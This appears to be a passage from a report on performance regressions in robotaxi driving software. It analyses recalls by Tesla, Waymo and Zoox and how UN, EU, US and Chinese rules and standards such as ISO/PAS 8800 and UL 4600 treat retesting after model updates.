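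Stopping the whole fleet makes sense when the developer can't confine a fault to particular conditions, for example if pedestrians disappear from the object list at random. The operator needs a remote command, places to park the cars, staff to collect them, and someone on duty with the authority to give the order. The cars should not all stop where they are, because hundreds of robotaxis standing in traffic could block ambulances. Some will therefore have to drive for a few more minutes with the fault. None of the companies in the cases below reported stopping its entire fleet.

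### What a recall filing can show

In the United States, a manufacturer reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The recall that follows is usually carried out by download if the defect is in driving software, and the cars often have the update before the public hears of the defect.

The manufacturer writes the report, so it is the company's own account. The form has a field for the cause of the defect. Tesla filled it in for its 2021 recall, but Waymo and Zoox left it blank in the four filings discussed here. (Waymo did explain the cause of its school-bus problem elsewhere on the form.) For the two recalls that Waymo filed in November 2026, the table relies on Reuters reports:

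| Case | Origin of the fault | Part at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, false braking, 2021 | Update | Perception, through a failed link between chips |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Update | Prediction and planning |
| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | Probably an original weakness | Planning |
| Waymo, freeway construction, spring 2026 | Probably an original weakness | Perception and planning |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
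| Waymo, police directions, 2026 | Unknown | Probably the link between perception and planning |
| Zoox, heavy smoke, 2026 | Unknown | Perception, possibly planning too |

None of these cases provides evidence of catastrophic forgetting. However, recalls are weak evidence of how often it happens in development, because forgetting that testers catch before release does not lead to a recall.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3

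Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its supervised driving software to a limited group of early users. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives the cause as a broken connection between two computer chips. The connection could break when the car left a standby mode in which one chip was asleep. The neural networks on that chip then ran irregularly and could output negative speeds for other vehicles, which triggered the warnings and the braking.

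The update introduced the fault and the object data was wrong, so this was a performance regression in perception. But Tesla traced the fault to communication between the chips, not to the networks' training, so the case is not an example of forgetting.

Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it, switched off collision warnings and automatic braking on affected cars, and returned some cars to an earlier version. Claims Journal (2021) quotes NHTSA's shorter description, that Tesla "uninstalled FSD 10.3". Switching off the two features stopped the false braking but also removed a real protection until the corrected version arrived. Tesla tested that version overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. By the time Tesla filed its report on 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 recalled cars had the corrected version or a later one. Tesla knew of no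 crashes or injuries.

The limited release worked here because the fault was common enough to appear overnight. A replay on the developer's servers would probably have missed it, because a server does not wake from a car's standby mode. A replay in a parked car could have caught it if the test had put the car to sleep and then woken it. Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault reliably by Sunday evening, so automating such a test was feasible.

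### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the clearest example among these cases of an ability lost through an update. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, the software sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a school bus as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

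The fault lay in prediction and planning. The car had yielded to the bus, so it could have passed a test of the object list alone. A change to the prediction method harmed an older feature, but Waymo does not report that a network lost anything it had learned.

Replaying recorded school-bus encounters through the old and new versions could have revealed the loss. Recorded frames normally stop matching the car's situation once it drives differently from the recording, but here both versions would probably have slowed or stopped similarly until the new one made the mistake. The test would only have needed to check whether the new version planned to drive on while the stop arm was out. A simulation with other traffic around the bus could then have shown what happened next.

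A small first release would probably have missed the fault. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault between 25 September and 14 November. At the fleet's 2 million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a release to 1 per cent of the cars would have led to fewer than one citation a year on average. The error rate was higher, because not every error leads to a citation.

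Waymo's own monitoring found the September event, and a rise in such events led engineers to the cause in October. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule. The fix reached the 3,067 affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. No collisions occurred, but the last of the 12 citations came nine days into that rollout, which shows a drawback of releasing a repair gradually.

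The August update may not explain every violation. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 in Austin between 19 August and 14 November. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution counted six in Atlanta since May, some of which may have happened before the update. If so, Waymo's cars also had an older weakness around school buses.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to narrow its domain by keeping its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). This would have removed more than eight hours of service a day. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had stopped driving at those times or planned to. Wilkins, in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School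 Buses*, recounts that the district's police chief told CNN the company had declined because it disagreed with the district about the risk.

### Violations after the school-bus fix

Waymo told KSAT that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the fleet received the fix, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

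One of the later incidents had a different cause from the one in Waymo's filing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary.

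The car's software was at least unsure about the bus, but its first action was correct, so a replay that ended when the car asked for help would have recorded a pass. To test the whole system, the operator could slip recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' queue and measure how often they answer correctly.

Waymo had also tried a live test in Austin. It brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The test lasted four hours, too short to rule out rare failures, and two or three more violations followed.

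To find out why violations continued, Waymo could replay each later case on the August release, the November fix and the current version. If only the current version fails, a later update has undone the repair. If the November version fails too, the repair was incomplete.

### Floods, construction zones and police directions

The flood recall of 2026 shows why a correct object list is not enough. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022, and Waymo does not blame any update. This suggests that the planning software had the weakness from the start, though Waymo does not report testing older versions on the same flood.

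A simulation that required the car to stop before the water on a flooded 40 mph road could have revealed the fault. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

Perception, and possibly planning, failed in the freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in April in which cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better measures for handling closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes those events to a failure to recognise the zone, a decision to prioritise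 avoiding other hazards, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June, and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The 3,871 affected cars had software dating as far back as March 2022, and Waymo does not link the fault to an update. The company had expanded its freeway service only the year before, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The fault is therefore more likely to be an original weakness that became dangerous on freeways than an ability the software lost in an update.

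Before expanding to freeways, Waymo could have checked whether its test suite included ramp closure signs and rows of cones at freeway speed. Labelled pictures would have tested whether the system recognized them, and a simulation with another hazard near the cones would have tested how it chose between the two.

The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California had barred its cars from freeways the week before, and Waymo then halted freeway service nationwide. It was still working on a remedy and reported no collisions or injuries. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the California regulator calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

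These reports do not establish whether the June repair was incomplete or a later update weakened it. Waymo could help settle this by running the June version on the autumn recordings. It could also run the current version on the spring recordings to check whether that version still handles the cases the June update was meant to fix.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to directions from police and other emergency workers. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November. Reuters gives no evidence that an earlier version handled the situation better. The perception system could not have seen the officer while the view was blocked, so the more likely fault is that the software stopped following the officer's last instruction.

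Testing for this requires a recording rather than single pictures. For example, a tester could take a recording in which an officer holds the car at a junction and add a passing lorry that hides the officer for three seconds. The car would still be expected to keep waiting.

### Zoox and heavy smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not closed off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under remote guidance. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says its software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, which suggests a fault in perception and perhaps in planning as well. Zoox found no similar events and no injuries.

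The recall covered 105 cars and the software they had run since 23 April. Zoox does not report that earlier software could detect such smoke, so the date alone does not show that an April update removed an ability. Zoox describes the repair as an improvement to an existing capability, but this does not show how well the older version worked either. Replaying the June recording on the version from before 23 April would show whether the April release made detection worse.

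A test set of smoke scenes could have revealed the fault before June, whatever its origin. Real recordings of smoke are rare, so testers would probably have to add artificial smoke to ordinary street scenes and confirm the results with a few real recordings. While Zoox prepared the repair, it strengthened its measures to keep cars away from active fires. Those measures depend on knowing where the fires are, and a car may reach a new fire before the operator hears of it. Zoox released the updated software to all affected cars on 15 July, 25 days after the incident.

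## What rules and standards require after approval

American federal law left Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to decide what to retest before they released an update. In Europe and Japan, a government authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, but its tests cover only the software that the manufacturer submitted. New UN rules extend official oversight into the years after approval, mainly through audits, documents and incident reports.

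### Two UN instruments and their dates

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two texts on automated driving systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). These systems do all of the driving while they are switched on, so the texts do not cover Level 2 software such as Tesla's. The two texts have largely the same requirements but belong to different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

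The UN Regulation belongs to a 1958 treaty under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. The Regulation takes effect when that period ends, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object. Some reports put the effective date about a month after the June vote, when the objection period had only just begun.

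The GTR falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the vote establishes a GTR, and each country then starts its own process to put some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. GTR No. 26 has therefore existed since 24 June 2026, but it binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it.

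### What the manufacturer has to maintain

UN News (2026) reports that a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system. The management system is a set of procedures and responsibilities, which for perception would include who may change a label, who can block a release and what happens after a failed test.

The January 2026 draft required audits but did not specify how often, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade body, pointed out. Governments have since proposed an interval for two older UN regulations. Germany and the United Kingdom want manufacturers to show at least every three years that their safety management still complies with Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a similar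 British proposal for driver assistance. These audits would examine procedures, and a perception model updated monthly would change about 36 times between audits three years apart.

The manufacturer also needs a safety case for its automated driving system. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's centre of gravity. The safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence that together should show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

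Suppose a developer claims that its car stops for stop signs in snow, and the evidence is that version 12 of the model recognised 2,990 of 3,000 such signs. Once the developer retrains the model, that result no longer describes the software driving the car. To keep the claim, the developer has to test version 13 the same way or explain why the old result still holds, and such an explanation is seldom possible with a neural network.

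After deployment, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. According to the Alliance, the thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. A car that runs a stop sign on an empty road would meet neither threshold. An authority might learn of such a failure only from the periodic reports, and only if the manufacturer's own monitoring had found it.

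### How the UN rules treat a changed model

UN vehicle regulations normally require manufacturers to report changes to an approved type, and the authority then decides whether it needs more test results. This procedure does not define which changes to a neural network are large enough to matter. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group that drafted the new rules listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for later work.

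A document on AI in vehicle safety systems, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, describes regulated systems as ones that do not learn on the road. It treats every retrained system as a new version that needs to be validated, verified and assessed again. The document only describes AI in vehicles and is not itself a regulation.

The UN rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, but this minimum level of safety applies to driving as a whole. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* recommends that manufacturers explain how they apply this comparison, but it does not favour any one method. A car could therefore lose the ability to recognise a rare sign and still be safer overall than the human driver its manufacturer chose for comparison.

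Missing a stop sign would still conflict with another requirement that the system obey traffic rules. The Alliance objects that this requirement and a ban on causing collisions are absolute, and that no driving system can always meet them. Whether or not that objection is right, an absolute requirement does not set an acceptable error rate for testers to use. If version 12 misses one stop sign in 10,000 and version 13 misses three, neither fully complies, and the rule does not determine whether the change is acceptable.

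SAE, a society of automotive engineers, proposed wording to explain when such a change becomes an unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a loss of capability counts only if its frequency and severity make it unreasonably dangerous within the declared operational design domain. This resembles the earlier weighting of negative flips by exposure and severity. The principle is sensible, but two testers could apply it to the same 150 lost signs and disagree about whether the loss counts.

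Further changes may follow. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, indicators that give early warning of danger, and an explicit link from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval. The United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision. Both documents came from the working group's plans for a second phase.

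### Standards for AI, hazards and safety cases

ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. All three cover the period after release but let the developer set the numbers. The German audit requirements by BSI, ZF and TÜViT also do not specify timing.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, from 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers the choice of training data, testing, the safety argument and measures during operation, such as field monitoring. A developer who retrains a sign detector has to re-examine the evidence that the change affects. This would normally mean rerunning the test suite, although the developer decides which slices it contains and what counts as a pass.

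**ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector misses a snow-covered sign although its camera and processor work perfectly. The standard classifies situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and directs developers to reduce both known and unknown hazards. Monitoring in operation serves mostly to find the unknown ones. But a developer who looks only for new situations will miss a performance regression, in which a situation already shown to be safe becomes hazardous again.

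**UL 4600** is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It requires an independent assessment and requires the developer to keep the safety case up to date as the product changes. It also uses safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in service. For example, a safety case might include the claim that the car is late to recognise at most 12 of every 1,000 signs. If the fleet records 21, as in the earlier example, the claim has failed and the developer has to investigate. The standard lets the developer choose this limit.

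### Software updates and the EU's AI Act

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates in countries that apply it, including the EU members and Japan. The manufacturer must identify the software in each vehicle, check whether an update affects approved functions, and keep records. If the update does, the manufacturer may need an extended approval. Each certificate for the update management system lasts up to three years.

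The regulation also requires that a vehicle can return to its previous software or reach a safe state if an update's installation fails or is interrupted. An update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle miss more stop signs does not count as a failure. Engineers can use the same mechanism to undo a drop in performance, but they must first detect the drop by other means.

The EU AI Act affects vehicles indirectly, because the European Commission must take the Act's requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and robustness into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply to cars covered by EU vehicle approval laws. The Act requires a new assessment after a high-risk system is substantially modified, but that provision does not directly govern robotaxi updates.

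*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is therefore the more important EU text. It sets the procedures and technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, and it requires a safety management system and reports from vehicles in use. It ties acceptable risk to the operational design domain but does not limit how much an update may reduce a vehicle's existing performance.

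### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve driving software in advance, but it can investigate a defect and require a recall. Federal law uses the standard of unreasonable risk, so a serious performance regression can be a defect, though nobody has to test for it before release. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 systems. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* proposes extending this reporting with some changes.

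NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the possible chapters include safety management, safety cases, test methods and improvements after deployment. The public can comment until 31 July 2027, so final guidance is unlikely before then. States have separate powers and can act quickly after a failure, as California did when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways.

China has set a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. (Level 3 software does the driving but may ask a person to take over.) According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's representative at a UN meeting in January described the standard as based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.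 The details in GlobalAutoRegs' summary cover how a car stops safely when it can no longer drive, and include no rule on retesting a changed model. A separate Chinese standard, GB 44496, covers software updates in much the same way as UN Regulation 156.

The table compares all these texts. An audit or certificate interval is not a test interval, because an auditor can renew a certificate without running the perception model on a single picture:

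| Text | Retest after a model change? | Test interval? | Limit on lost abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | In effect, to keep the safety case valid; official retest at the authority's discretion | None identified | No figure; no unreasonable risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, to the extent the change affects the evidence | No | Developer sets it |
| ISO 21448 | Yes, to the extent the change affects hazards | No | Developer sets it |
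| UL 4600 | Yes, to the extent the change affects the safety case | No | Developer sets it |
| UN Regulation 156 | Check the effect on approved functions | No; certificate lasts up to three years | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Authority decides when the approved type changes | None identified | No figure; acceptable risk depends on the domain |
| EU AI Act | Not directly for approved vehicles | No | No |
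| US federal rules | No | No | No figure; unreasonable risk is a defect |
| China's GB 44721 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Management rules or repeated tests

The new UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). One reason to prefer this approach is that a robotaxi in Phoenix and a lorry on a German motorway need different tests. Any fixed list of tests would also soon omit new signs and hazards, and developers could tune their models to a test they knew in advance. Monitoring covers what happens on the roads where the vehicles drive, including events that no tester thought of.

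Consumer Reports accepts the value of safety cases but wants independent checks and objective criteria. It warns that without them, the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough, and the safety case becomes mere paperwork. In its survey of 2,130 American adults, 59 per cent strongly supported and another 20 per cent somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect other vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver does. The survey is not evidence that such a test would work.

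The Alliance shares part of this criticism. It says that process rules depend on the judgement of the people involved and set no minimum level of performance, and it wants objective, measurable requirements. But it opposes official review before deployment and doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess the full range of complex situations. It prefers self-certification, with audits of documents and official attention to vehicles already on the road. It warns that extensive documentation could slow the release of improvements.

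The doubt about technical capacity also applies to process rules. The Alliance itself says that no country can yet assess a safety case in the depth the draft requires. Judging hundreds of pages of argument about a neural network arguably takes more expertise than counting the stop signs it missed.

A stronger objection to fixed tests is the shortage of agreed performance measures. According to the Alliance, NHTSA has acknowledged that the data and methods for performance standards do not yet exist, which makes it hard to decide how safe an automated vehicle must be. Detecting a regression is easier, because the tester only has to check whether a new version can still do what the previous one did. Authorities could limit negative flips, cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, on stop signs, pedestrians and school buses without first settling how well a careful human drives.

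An independent body could not use one suite of recorded frames to test every manufacturer's cars, because frames suit only the type of camera and lidar that produced them. It would need to borrow a car from each developer, make its own recordings and keep them sealed.

A physical vision test on a track avoids the problem of different sensors but can reveal only common failures. If each sign takes two minutes to test, then by the rule of three, showing a miss rate below 1 per cent requires ten hours of driving without a miss, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires 1,000 hours.

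Monitoring can find rarer failures because a fleet meets so many signs, but only after the update has reached the road. The European Commission hopes to use indicators that change before crashes occur. In research it presented in October 2026, distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The data came from SHRP2, an American study of people driving their own cars, and included 1,402 crashes. This indicator would not register a car missing a stop sign at an empty junction, because there would be no vehicle ahead.

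Repeated testing is therefore the better safeguard for known abilities, with monitoring to find what the tests leave out. The January draft of the UN framework let each country decide whether to run its own confirmatory tests, so an authority could choose test scenarios from the safety case and repeat them after major updates. The authority would need a fast procedure for urgent repairs.

The test also has to suit the software. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider systems in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, and notes that the causes of their errors are hard to trace. These systems may have no object list that an outside body could score, so it would have to test whether the car stops instead. The working group put such systems on the agenda of its December 2026 meeting in The Hague, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
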